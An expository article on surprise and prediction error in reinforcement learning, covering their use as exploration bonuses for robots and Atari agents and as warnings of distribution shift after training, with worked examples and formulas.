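# Surprise as intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning, and prediction error as a warning of distribution shift

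## Background: policies, predictive models and what changes after training

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many of these agents also learn a model that predicts what they will observe next. Researchers call the gap between prediction and observation surprise, or prediction error. During training, they add a bonus for surprise to the agent's reward so that it seeks out parts of its world that it cannot yet predict. After training, some researchers monitor the prediction error for signs that the world has changed, hoping that the agent can slow down, stop or hand over control when the error suddenly grows.

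That hope rests on an argument with several steps, each of which needs its own evidence. Stating the steps requires some terms, most of which can be explained using the example of a walking robot.

### A robot learns to walk

Engineers commonly train a four-legged robot's controller in a simulator, where falls do no damage, and then copy the trained controller to the real robot. At every moment the robot is in some state s, which consists of the angles and speeds of its joints and the tilt and velocity of its body. It then takes an action a. In *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (2026), the robot has three motors in each leg, and the action is a list of twelve target positions, one per joint. A simple conventional controller converts these targets into motor torques. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025)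 uses the same arrangement for a two-legged robot. Its learned controller issues new targets 40 times a second, and the conventional controller corrects the motors 1,000 times a second.

The policy is the rule that picks the action, written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) gives a toy world with three states, where taking a particular action in one state leads to another state with probability 0.7 and earns a reward of 5. Nobody could write out the robot's transition probabilities as a table, but they serve the same purpose, covering outcomes such as a foot landing a little to the left or the floor giving slightly.

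The reward r is a number that scores each step. The main term for the compliant-footed quadruped is exp(−‖v − v_cmd‖²/σ), where v is the robot's horizontal velocity and v_cmd is the velocity the operator requested. This term equals 1 when the two match and shrinks towards 0 as the difference grows, with σ setting how quickly. Other terms subtract points for a sagging body, jerky commands and fast-moving joints. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that discounting by γ amounts to assuming that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and 40 decisions a second, the return therefore has a horizon of about 100 steps, or two and a half seconds.

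A real robot does not sense its whole state. For example, it has no sensor that measures how slippery the next patch of floor will be. The policy has to work from observations, which reveal only part of the state, and it may need a memory to make up for what is missing. A common solution is a recurrent network, whose internal values carry a summary of past observations from step to step. This allows the robot's recent slips to influence its next stride.

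A dynamics model, or world model, is a learned approximation of the transition probabilities. It takes the present observation and an action and predicts what comes next. Some training methods, including the humanoid walker's, are "model-free", meaning they don't use one. DreamerV3, a widely used model-based algorithm, trains a world model and a policy together. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) describes how DreamerV3 makes its predictions. An encoder compresses the sensor readings into a short code, and a recurrent network adds a summary of what came before. The policy uses these to pick an action, and the model predicts the next code. The policy then picks an action for the predicted situation, and the cycle repeats, for sixteen steps in the paper's experiments. A decoder turns each predicted code back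 into predicted sensor readings and a predicted reward. The policy does much of its learning from these imagined sequences, so it needs far fewer real trials.

Once training ends, engineers usually throw the world model away. Domberg and Schildbach propose to keep it running and to compare its predictions with what the sensors report a moment later. (Someone who wanted the same check on a model-free policy would have to train a dynamics model separately, preferably on the same experience.)

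### When the reward almost never comes

The walking reward above is dense, meaning that it scores every step. Designing it takes work, because somebody has to judge how much each aspect of walking matters. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), which covers another quadruped, the reward weights range from +5 for keeping to the commanded speed, through −0.0005 for joint torque, to −100 for pushing a joint past its limit.

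Many tasks have sparse rewards, which Murphy defines as rewards that are zero for almost all states and actions. Suppose a robot that can already walk earns 1 for touching a flag somewhere in a maze and 0 for everything else. The simplest way to explore is to act at random some of the time. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the action it currently rates highest with probability 1 − ε. But if the route to the flag has twenty junctions with four exits each, and one wrong turn ends the attempt, a robot that chooses at random succeeds about once in a trillion tries (4²⁰ is roughly 1.1 × 10¹²). Until it succeeds, every attempt returns zero, which gives the learning algorithm no basis for favoring one attempt over another.

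*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) cites 1990 work by Mozer and Bachrach, which found that simple random exploration is enough when there are few states, but that harder tasks need a method that covers the states faster. The survey also notes that a real robot choosing actions at random will repeat unsafe ones.

An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own experience, such as a bonus for entering places it has seldom visited or cannot yet predict. This gives the robot in the maze a reason to try the unexplored corridor before it has touched the flag. Yuan describes such rewards as most useful where the task's own rewards are sparse or missing.

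During training, rewarding surprise leads the agent toward situations where its prediction error is large. This is reasonable in a simulator, where a fall only requires a reset. After training, a fall may break the machine, so an alarm based on the same error is meant to keep the agent away from such situations.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in use and those it trained on. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) calls an execution out of distribution when a learned policy runs in an environment unfamiliar from training. Engineers often randomly vary friction, mass or lighting in the simulator, a practice called domain randomisation, so that the real world is more likely to fall within the range the policy has handled. For example, a wet floor is not a shift for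 a robot that trained on surfaces ranging from ice to rubber.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, formalise what changes after training with a variable they call the context. It stays constant within an episode and determines everything about the environment except the set of available actions. The generalisation gap is the fall in average return when a policy trained on one set of contexts is tested on another. A small gap does not show that a policy is good, because a policy that acts at random does equally badly on both sets and has a gap of about zero.

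Sometimes only the observations change. Suppose a robot that steers by camera moves from the plain grey hall of its simulator to a room with patterned wallpaper. Its legs, the floor and its destination are the same, but every image is new. Some benchmarks create this kind of change deliberately by recolouring objects or moving the camera. Wallpaper doesn't affect a robot that senses only its own joints, but a sensor with a flipped axis would cause a similar problem. Domberg and Schildbach encountered a flipped sensor axis when they moved a quadcopter's controller from simulation to the real aircraft.

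In other cases the dynamics change, so that the same action in the same state has different consequences. Domberg and Schildbach raised gravity by 50% for a simulated two-legged walker, which dropped to its knees and kept tripping as it tried to get up. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), they cut three motors in one hind leg of a simulated quadruped to a third of their speed. They also pulled socks over the rear wheels of a real model car to reduce its grip. Moving from a simulator to real hardware usually changes the dynamics somewhat too, since no simulator gets the physics exactly right.

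The task can change while the physics and scenery stay the same. For example, the flag might be at the east end of the maze throughout training and at the west end afterwards. The robot may still walk east without error but get no reward. Kirk and colleagues note that where the reward varies, a single policy often needs some indication of the current goal to solve all the variants. Some policies therefore take the goal as an extra input. A policy trained without that input has to detect the change from its observations, which may not show it.

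Finally, the agent's own errors can take it into unfamiliar states even when nothing in the world has changed. Suppose the robot puts a foot down slightly wrong and its body tilts further than it usually did in training. The policy, with little experience of that tilt, picks a poor correction, and the tilt grows. Half a second later the robot is in a posture that hardly ever occurred in training. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows how much an unusual state can matter, although there the experimenters created the state, not the agent's errors. In a version of the arcade game Amidar whose internal state they could edit, one minor edit cut a trained agent's reward by an order of magnitude.

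These categories do not quite match those in the surveys. Kirk and colleagues and *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) both sort shifts by the component of the environment that differs: the initial state, the dynamics, the reward or the observation function. That scheme covers the wallpaper, the gravity and the flag, as well as an unfamiliar starting position, but it excludes the stumble because no component of the environment differs. Real cases can also combine categories. Heavy gravity changed the dynamics, and the walker then had to act from its knees, a position competent walkers are seldom in.

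Benchmarks also vary the dynamics less often than the initial state or the observations. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the initial state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Only one varies the dynamics alone. Kirk and colleagues explain that redrawing a scene or rearranging its objects takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Most of the available environments are therefore less useful for studying how errors in predicted dynamics behave.

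### What "without retraining" allows

A frozen policy keeps the weights it had at the end of training. "Without retraining" means that the robot does not use new experience to adjust those weights. It may still have a memory, use a monitor that compares predictions with sensor readings, and switch to another controller, for example one that crouches, stops or calls a human operator.

Kirk and colleagues make a similar distinction with the term "zero-shot", which rules out further training in the test environments but allows a policy with memory to adapt within a single episode. For example, a recurrent policy that trained on many floors may shorten its stride after two slips. This counts as acting without retraining because the policy's weights have not changed.

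The 2026 system of Domberg and Schildbach does change its weights after deployment. When its prediction errors stray more than three standard deviations from their running average, it starts fine-tuning both the world model and the policy. The damaged quadruped took about four minutes on average to recover a stable walk, and it tripped and sometimes fell in the meantime. The model car, newly transferred from simulation, needed about eight minutes of driving to adapt, which included crashes. Fine-tuning may well be the better solution in the long run, but during those minutes the robot still has to act with weights that do not yet fit the new situation.

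Kirk and colleagues give two other reasons to keep the weights fixed. Current algorithms are often not safe or data-efficient enough to learn in the real world. In high-stakes uses, an operator may also pay for an expensive audit of the policy, and would have to repeat it after every update.

### The argument in four premises

Domberg and Schildbach (2025) come close to stating the whole argument. A world model of the DreamerV3 type reconstructs the kind of data it trained on well and other data poorly. The policy trained on the same data. They therefore assume that a noticeable prediction error coincides with an observation too unfamiliar for the policy to make a productive decision. Once the error passes a threshold, the system can trigger a suitable measure, and they name an emergency stop. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

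1. A model trained alongside the policy predicts well on familiar ground.
2. Its error rises when the situation changes.
3. High error marks situations in which the policy will do badly.
4. The alarm comes early enough, and some available response does better than carrying on.

A walking robot steps onto a frozen pond. During training, its model learned to predict, within a small margin, where each foot would be a few tenths of a second later. On the ice, a foot slides away from its predicted position and the prediction error rises. Because the policy learned its gait on floors with grip, the rising error signals a coming fall. It triggers an alarm while the robot is still upright, and the robot crouches, which works better than taking another stride would have.

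Each of those premises needs a different measurement. An experimenter can check the first two by recording the error before and after a known change, without measuring how well the robot performs. The third needs a record of the policy's returns or failures to compare with the errors. Domberg and Schildbach assume it in both of their papers, and *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* likewise treats unpredictable outcomes as expected when a policy runs in a significantly different environment. The fourth needs a comparison between a robot that acts on the alarm and an identical one that ignores it, including the effects of false alarms. The result will also depend on the machine, because cutting the motors lets a model car roll to a halt but makes a quadcopter fall.

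## What surprise measures

On the frozen pond, the robot's foot moved in a way its model had not predicted. Measuring that mismatch requires a definition of surprise. In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) compared 18 definitions, largely from neuroscience and psychology, and found no consensus on which to use. In their example, someone expects a sunny morning, opens the curtains and sees snow. Surprise could mean that the forecast was wrong, or it could mean how much the person must now lower their trust in forecasts. These can differ because a forecast can be wrong through bad luck, which gives the person no reason to trust forecasts less.

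### Squared error and surprisal

The simplest measure needs a model that makes one best guess, μ(s, a), at the next state. The squared prediction error is

‖s′ − μ(s, a)‖²

which adds up the squared differences between the observed state s′ and the guess, over all the coordinates of the state. If the model puts the robot's next foothold 30 cm ahead and the foot lands at 33 cm, that coordinate contributes 9. The number takes no account of how accurate a prediction could have been. A miss of 3 cm is ordinary on loose gravel and alarming on a laboratory floor.

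Surprisal needs a model that gives a probability to every possible next state. Writing φ for the model's weights, the surprisal of what happened is

−log P_φ(s′ | s, a)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. *Leveraged Learning* (2026) sets out the basic properties. An outcome to which the model assigned probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, heads on a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The surprisals of independent events add up because their probabilities multiply.

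Squared error turns out to be a special case. Suppose the model's prediction for each of n coordinates is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. Taking the negative logarithm of the Gaussian formula gives

−log P_φ(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ [(s′ᵢ − μᵢ)² / 2σᵢ² + log σᵢ] + (n/2) log 2π

If every σᵢ has the same fixed value σ, surprisal is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. The two measures therefore rank events identically, and an alarm threshold on one converts into a threshold on the other.

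Surprise and prediction error differ once the model also learns how uncertain to be, as in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam and Sastry, 2017). For the same 3 cm miss, the bracketed part of the formula is 4.5 nats on the laboratory floor, where σ = 1 cm (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). On gravel, where σ = 3 cm, it is 1.6 nats. A step on gravel that lands exactly where the model predicted still scores 1.1, compared with 0 on the floor, because the log σ term penalises vague predictions.

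For continuous quantities such as position, P_φ is a probability density, which can exceed 1, so surprisal can be negative. Changing the units from centimetres to millimetres also shifts surprisal. A single value therefore means little except in comparison with others from the same model.

### Noise and model error in one number

Let P be the true transition probabilities, or true dynamics. The average surprisal over the outcomes that P produces is E[−log P_φ]. Adding and subtracting log P inside the average splits it in two:

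E[−log P_φ] = E[−log P] + E[log P − log P_φ] = H(P) + D_KL(P‖P_φ)

H(P) is the entropy of the true dynamics at that state and action. It is irreducible noise, the average surprisal that would remain even with a perfect model. D_KL(P‖P_φ), the KL divergence of the true dynamics from the model, measures model error. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model matches the true dynamics. Better data and more training can reduce this error.

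A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 1 bit on every toss, and further training can't lower the average. If the model instead gives heads a probability of 0.9, its surprise is 0.15 bits on heads and 3.32 bits on tails, for an average of 1.74 bits. The excess of 0.74 bits over the entropy is the KL divergence, and training can remove all of it.

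Average squared error splits the same way, into the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between the model's prediction and the true mean. Both measures therefore mix noise with model error, and noise and model error can both change when the environment changes.

### What Achiam and Sastry wanted to reward

Achiam and Sastry wanted their agent to seek out places where its model was wrong, so they began with the KL divergence itself. Their ideal policy maximises

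L(π) + η E[D_KL(P‖P_φ)]

where L(π) is the expected return from the task, η sets the weight of exploration, and the average runs over the states and actions that the policy visits. The model trains on transitions the agent has already made. Its error should be small there and larger in unfamiliar places. For a single transition the bonus would be η(log P − log P_φ). The agent can compute log P_φ, but log P requires the true dynamics, which it does not know.

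One of their two solutions is to leave out the entropy and use surprisal, −log P_φ, as the bonus. They consider this reasonable while the entropy is finite and small and the model is still far from the truth. A footnote extends it to deterministic worlds with continuous states, where the entropy is infinite, by arguing that the entropy is then a constant the policy cannot affect. Treating an infinite quantity as a constant is not rigorous, but the practical point is sounder, because noise that is equal everywhere gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another.

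Their other solution compares the model with an improved version of itself, whose weights are φ′. The KL divergence can be rewritten as

D_KL(P‖P_φ) = D_KL(P‖P_φ′) + E[log P_φ′ − log P_φ]

Since D_KL(P‖P_φ′) cannot be negative, the average on the right is never more than the quantity they wanted. It is a lower bound, and it gets tighter as φ′ gets closer to the truth. They therefore take φ′ to be the weights after k more training updates. At iteration t the bonus, before scaling by η, is

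log P_φₜ(s′ | s, a) − log P_φₜ₋ₖ(s′ | s, a)

K-step learning progress is the fall in a transition's surprisal after k updates of the model. Rearranging the equation above shows that its average equals D_KL(P‖P_φ) − D_KL(P‖P_φ′), which is the model error that the updates removed. The entropy cancels because the updates don't change how noisy the world is.

Suppose the robot's model assigns a probability of 1/64 to a foot sliding on polished tile. The first slide then has a surprisal of 6 bits. After some updates the model assigns the same event a probability of 1/4, which lowers its surprisal to 2 bits, so learning progress is 4 bits. If feet actually slide there a quarter of the time, every later slide will still have a surprisal of 2 bits, but learning progress on it will be zero. For the fair coin, once the model assigns heads a probability of 1/2, surprisal is 1 bit per toss and learning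 progress is zero.

When P_φ equals P, a surprisal bonus rewards only entropy, so the agent has an incentive to seek the noisiest transitions. Achiam and Sastry accept this but reply that the agent should have found the task's real reward long before then. Learning progress avoids this problem, but it depends on the training procedure as well as the world. A model that is too small, or whose training has stalled, makes no progress even where its error is large.

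### Surprise as a change of belief

Learning progress compares two settings of one model. Bayesian surprise starts from a probability distribution over many candidate models and measures how far one observation moves it. If h is the agent's history so far, the Bayesian surprise of a transition is

D_KL(P(φ | h, a, s′) ‖ P(φ | h))

the KL divergence between the beliefs after and before the observation. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, trace this definition to the researchers Itti and Baldi, who named its unit the "wow". One wow corresponds to a doubling of the probability of a single model.

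For example, a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the agent thinks both equally likely. It expects heads with probability 3/4. If it sees heads, its belief in the two-headed coin rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If it sees tails, it becomes certain that the coin is fair.

| Outcome | Probability beforehand | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 3/4 | 0.42 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Tails | 1/4 | 2.00 bits | 1.00 bit |
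| Average | | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits |

The averages differ by half a bit, which is the average randomness of the toss. A toss has 1 bit of randomness if the coin is fair and 0 if it has two heads, and the two cases are equally likely. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove the general result that expected surprisal equals the expected information gain (another name for average Bayesian surprise) plus the noise that would remain if the agent knew the true dynamics.

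This is the Bayesian counterpart of the entropy-plus-KL identity, but it averages over the agent's own beliefs, so an agent could compute it without knowing P. However, the candidate models must include the true one. If the coin has two tails, the agent is certain after the first toss that the coin is fair, and twenty more tails in a row will not change that belief, because no other candidate is left.

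Surprisal and Bayesian surprise can differ widely for the same event. Barto and colleagues describe a television screen showing static. Each frame has very high surprisal because it is one of an enormous number of equally likely patterns, but Bayesian surprise fades as the viewer soon learns to expect random frames. They also adapt a case from Itti and Baldi in which every candidate model assigns an observation the same low probability. If that probability is 1/64, the observation has a surprisal of 6 bits but doesn't change the agent's beliefs, so its Bayesian surprise is zero.

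Bayesian surprise also takes a lot of computation, because it requires an explicit set of possible worlds and Bayesian inference over them, which Elmoznino and colleagues describe as generally intractable. They asked whether a sequence model, which improves its predictions by reading the trajectory so far without changing its weights, could be used instead. They proved that no formula built from a finite number of the model's predictions equals the information gain in every environment. They had more success in a restricted setting, where an action's outcome does not depend on the current state.

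Another difficulty, described by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) in *Mutual Information Surprise*, is that each new observation changes an agent's beliefs less as data accumulate, until the agent becomes "stubborn". Their example is the discovery of the J particle, which lived unusually long for its class. One such observation would hardly have changed physicists' beliefs about particle lifetimes, so its Bayesian surprise would have been small. Confidence-corrected surprise deals with this by comparing the agent's current beliefs with those that a newcomer with no prior opinion would form from the same observation. Bayes factor surprise divides the probability that such a newcomer would have given the observation by the probability that the experienced agent gave it. Both require choosing the newcomer's starting beliefs, a choice that Wang and colleagues call difficult and subjective.

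For a deployed robot, the practical difference between these measures is whether the model has to change. The robot can compute squared error and surprisal at every step with fixed model weights, but learning progress requires further training, and Bayesian surprise requires updated beliefs. An engineer could allow either kind of change while keeping the policy frozen, but the monitor would then be a learning system itself.

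### Novelty, reward error and policy entropy

State novelty is the rarity of a state in the agent's experience. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, define it for a small world of 11 states as

N(s) = −log[(C(s) + 1) / (t + 11)]

where C(s) counts visits to state s during t steps. The formula looks like surprisal, but its probability ignores what the agent has just seen and done. Surprise depends on the probability of the next state given the present state and action.

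Something novel can be unsurprising, such as the kitchen without a fridge after your room-mate has told you that the fridge is going away for repair. Something familiar can also be surprising, as when you press the unlock button on your key and then find your own car door locked, an example from Barto and colleagues. Xu and colleagues built this contrast into an experiment in which twelve people learned a route through a network of images by clicking on discs. After five rounds, the experimenters secretly swapped two images that everyone had already seen, so that they appeared in the wrong places. Novelty-seeking explained people's exploration better than surprise-seeking did, but surprise affected how fast they learned.

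The boundary between novelty and surprise is less clear in machine learning, where programmers often call an observation novel if a model of past data gives it a low probability. Barto and colleagues object that this is surprisal, not novelty. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a mathematical link between novelty and belief change: visit counts can be read as the information gain of an agent that keeps a probability model of its observations.

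Reward prediction error is the learning signal of value-based methods, which estimate V(s), the return to expect from state s. After each step the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The error δ is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. If the flag in the maze has moved, a model of the robot's movements still predicts the trip to the old location accurately, but δ becomes negative there because the reward is missing. If a robot with a camera encounters new wallpaper, its image predictions are badly wrong, but δ may stay at zero. A world model like DreamerV3's also predicts reward, so the missing flag would cause an error in its reward prediction.

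The entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), measures how random the agent's choice of action is, and can be calculated without observing what happens next. A robot that picks evenly among four exits has a policy entropy of 2 bits even if it knows where each one leads. If it always takes the same exit, its policy entropy is zero, even if it cannot predict whether it will slip on ice there.

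### Mutual information surprise

The main proposal of Wang and colleagues, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025 and came out in the *INFORMS Journal on Data Science* in August 2026, treats surprise as a sign of learning instead of a sign of anomaly. It concerns any system with inputs x and outputs y. The mutual information between them,

I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y | x)

is the amount by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output. Wang and colleagues estimate it from n observations by sorting them into bins, estimate it again after m more, and define mutual information surprise as the change:

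MIS = Î₍ₙ₊ₘ₎ − Îₙ

Some change is likely by chance alone. They prove that, under certain assumptions about sample sizes, if the true mutual information is constant, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the change stays within

log((m + n)/n) ± √(2m log(2/ρ)) · log(m + n)/(m + n)

With 100 old observations, 20 new ones and ρ = 0.1, that range is about −0.25 to 0.62 nats. A change above the range counts as "enlightenment" and one below it as "frustration". Frustration can mean that the system keeps sampling the same small region, that noise has increased, or that the process has drifted. Enlightenment can come from reduced noise or from discovering new outputs, but also from exploring too aggressively without checking the results.

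After 100 initial samples, they tested the measure on a simple rule in which the output is the last digit of the input. The measure fell below its range when the system was shown one familiar pair 100 times, and also when the outputs were replaced with random digits. It stayed within the range for new inputs that followed the old rule, while surprisal and a form of Bayesian surprise, both computed one observation at a time, spiked erratically. The proposal adds a judgement over a batch of observations, with a lower limit as well as an upper one. It therefore flags repetition that teaches the system nothing, which an ordinary surprisal alarm would miss.

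In a simulation of moving pollution sensors, a policy that reacted to the measure cut the average error of the estimated map by 24% to 76%, depending on the sampling method it supervised. A second policy, which discarded old data whenever the running total of surprisal passed 2.3 nats, made the maps much worse than no supervision. That threshold makes the second policy a weak comparison, though, because a running total of surprisal can climb even when the world hasn't changed. For a fair coin, it passes 2.3 nats on the fourth toss.

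The measure would also need adapting before a walking robot could use it as a warning. It cannot detect a change from a single observation, and Wang and colleagues leave a version for continuous quantities to future work. They also count a system as unchanged while its mutual information is constant, even if the relation between inputs and outputs has changed. If a sensor axis flips its sign, for example, the flipped reading carries as much information about the robot's tilt as the correct one did. The estimate might dip while old and new readings are mixed, but a policy that relies on the old sign would be wrong from the first step.

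## Surprise as a reward for exploration

During training, a surprise bonus encourages the robot in the maze to try new corridors. Amin and colleagues adopt Thrun's 1992 distinction between undirected exploration, which picks actions at random, and directed exploration, which uses what the agent has learned to decide where to go next. Surprise bonuses are a form of directed exploration.

### The training loop

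Achiam and Sastry set out the loop for their own bonuses, and most other methods follow the same steps with small variations:

1. The agent acts under its current policy for a few thousand steps and stores every transition (s, a, s′) in a memory of recent experience.
2. The model, as it stood before those steps, scores each transition by surprise.
3. The program multiplies each score by a coefficient η and adds it to the task's reward, giving r′ = r + η × surprise.
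4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy as though r′ were the task's reward.
5. The model trains on transitions from the memory, and the loop starts again.

The last step makes the bonus shrink in places the agent has already visited. Suppose the robot enters a side corridor and the model had assigned a probability of 1/32 to what it finds there, so the surprisal is 5 bits. After some training, the model assigns the same events a probability of 1/2, and the surprisal drops to 1 bit. A neighbouring corridor that still gives 5 bits is now the better choice. Because the policy maximises the sum of rewards over many steps, it can also learn to cross familiar rooms that give almost no reward to reach an unfamiliar one. Scoring has to come before training, because a model already trained on the new corridor would give a surprisal too low to reflect how unfamiliar the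 corridor was.

When surprise is the reward, the reward for a given action keeps changing, but reinforcement learning algorithms usually assume that it stays the same. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (Stadie, Levine and Abbeel, 2015) acknowledges this problem but reports no serious trouble from it in practice.

### Keeping the bonus in proportion

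Raw surprise has no natural scale. Burda, Edwards and colleagues point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that prediction errors vary greatly between environments and between early and late training, making it hard to find one setting that works everywhere. If touching the flag earns a reward of 1 and the robot collects 5 nats of surprisal at each of 500 steps, the unscaled bonus totals 2,500, so touching the flag barely changes the return.

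Achiam and Sastry therefore recalculate the coefficient at every iteration:

η = η₀ / max(1, |average surprise in the batch|)

This keeps the average bonus per step at or below η₀. In most of the robot-control tasks, η₀ was 0.001 and an attempt lasted at most 500 steps. The bonus therefore added at most about 0.5 per attempt on average, while reaching the goal earned at least 1. Once the average surprise falls below 1, the coefficient stops rising, so the bonus can shrink as the model improves.

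The sign of the bonus also matters. Surprisal can be negative for continuous quantities, and a negative bonus penalizes the agent slightly at each step. An agent that can die would then do better by dying early. In such environments, Achiam and Sastry shift all the bonuses so that their average is not negative.

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, divide each bonus by a typical value from recent attempts, calculated using medians, so that only the relative sizes of the bonuses matter. They argue that the result is much the same, because once the model has learned everything, all transitions receive similar bonuses and none attracts the agent more than another. They also varied η, the weight given to the bonus, on MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The agent explored at the expense of the goal when η was too high, and did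 no better than an agent without a bonus when η was too low. A wide range of values between those extremes worked.

### From curiosity and boredom to Atari

Burda and colleagues trace two versions of the idea, rewarding prediction error and rewarding improvement in prediction, to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. One of his papers from that year is titled *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*. Curiosity leads the agent to seek what its model cannot yet predict, and boredom leads it to move on once the model can predict it.

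Stadie and colleagues applied prediction error to Atari arcade games, which their agent played from the images on the screen. A model that predicted the next image pixel by pixel was useless for exploration, because it gave nearly the same bonus at most steps. They therefore compressed each image with an autoencoder, a network that learns to squeeze an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. If e(s) is the code for screen s and M is the dynamics model, their bonus is

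(β / tC) × ‖e(s′) − M(e(s), a)‖² / (largest such error so far)

Dividing by the largest error keeps that part of the bonus between 0 and 1. The step count t in the denominator, with constants β and C, makes the bonus decay on a fixed schedule even if the model has learned nothing.

They tested 14 games, chosen because earlier methods did badly on them or because human experts did much better. The agents used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return of each available action. Each agent trained for 5 million steps, and the scores are averages over three trials. One version of the bonus used an autoencoder trained in advance, and another retrained it during play. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the retrained version scored 4,472, compared with 2,106 for DQN with ε-greedy exploration. In Frostbite, the version trained in advance scored 649, compared with 369 for the same baseline. In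 Bowling, the agent without a bonus settled on knocking down six pins per frame. The model soon learned to predict that outcome, so the bonus led the agent to try other release points, and its score roughly doubled.

Stadie and colleagues report that bonuses gave the fastest learning, measured by the area under the score curve, in 7 of the 14 games. Their appendix shows six wins and a tie in Montezuma's Revenge, where every method scored zero. The count of seven also takes the better of two bonus versions in each game, which inflates it somewhat.

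In Q*bert, adding a surprise bonus lowered the final score from 4,649 to about 3,300. The background changes colour after the first level, and the model could not adapt quickly to the new images. Its prediction errors were large everywhere, so nearly every state received almost the same bonus.

### VIME: rewarding information gain

VIME, short for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration, rewards Bayesian surprise instead of prediction error. Houthooft and colleagues approximate this surprise using a Bayesian neural network as the dynamics model. Each weight in the network is a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and standard deviation σᵢ, instead of a single number. For every transition, the program calculates how these distributions would change if the model trained on that transition alone. The bonus is the KL divergence between the changed distributions and the old ones.

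One approximate optimisation step is enough to calculate it. Leaving aside changes to the standard deviations, their formula reduces to

bonus ≈ ½ λ² Σᵢ σᵢ² gᵢ²

where gᵢ is the gradient for weight i (how strongly the transition pulls on it) and λ is the step size. A transition therefore earns a large bonus when it pulls hard on weights about which the model is still uncertain. If the model has settled, the σᵢ are small, and even a badly predicted outcome earns little.

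The experiments used simulated control tasks with rewards only at the goal: escaping the valley in MountainCar, swinging a pole upright in CartPoleSwingup, and moving a two-legged "cheetah" five units forward in HalfCheetah. Each method ran 10 times with different random seeds. Agents that explored by adding Gaussian noise to their actions almost never reached a goal. Agents given a bonus for plain prediction error also did badly, while those using VIME reached the goal in most cases. VIME also made progress on SwimmerGather, where a swimming robot has to learn to move before it can collect "apples" and avoid "bombs". On the ordinary CartPole task, better exploration was unnecessary because the reward already guided the agent.

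*Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) offers some independent support. It repeated the comparison on three tasks, and the noise-only agent again rarely reached the goal. Switching to a dynamics model that represented uncertainty better made exploration more efficient on all three. Since the policy algorithm was the same throughout, the quality of the uncertainty estimate seems to have made the difference.

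The evidence that agents need information gain in particular is weaker. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) describes a comparison of VIME with SimHash, which sorts states into bins and rewards the agent for reaching rarely visited ones. VIME did better on HalfCheetah, the two were comparable on MountainCar, and SimHash did better on SwimmerGather.

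Houthooft and colleagues also ran a small test relevant to using surprise as a warning. They trained a Bayesian network on a simple curve and, just before training step 10,000, introduced data from outside the range it had seen. The KL divergence spiked immediately, then subsided as the network learned the new data. This suggests that information gain can rise in response to unfamiliar input, although the test had only one input variable and no policy.

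### A cheaper bonus, and a test of the tests

Achiam and Sastry replaced the Bayesian network with an ordinary one that outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate of the next state. They tested surprisal and learning progress on VIME's three sparse tasks and on a new task in which a swimming robot receives no reward until it has moved two units from its start. They also tested surprisal on SwimmerGather. They trained the policy with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can change in one update.

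Over 10 seeds, TRPO without a bonus had median and upper-quartile scores of zero on all five tasks. The surprisal bonus gave good results on every task and clearly beat a bonus for plain prediction error on the harder ones, which suggests that the learned variances help identify what is unfamiliar.

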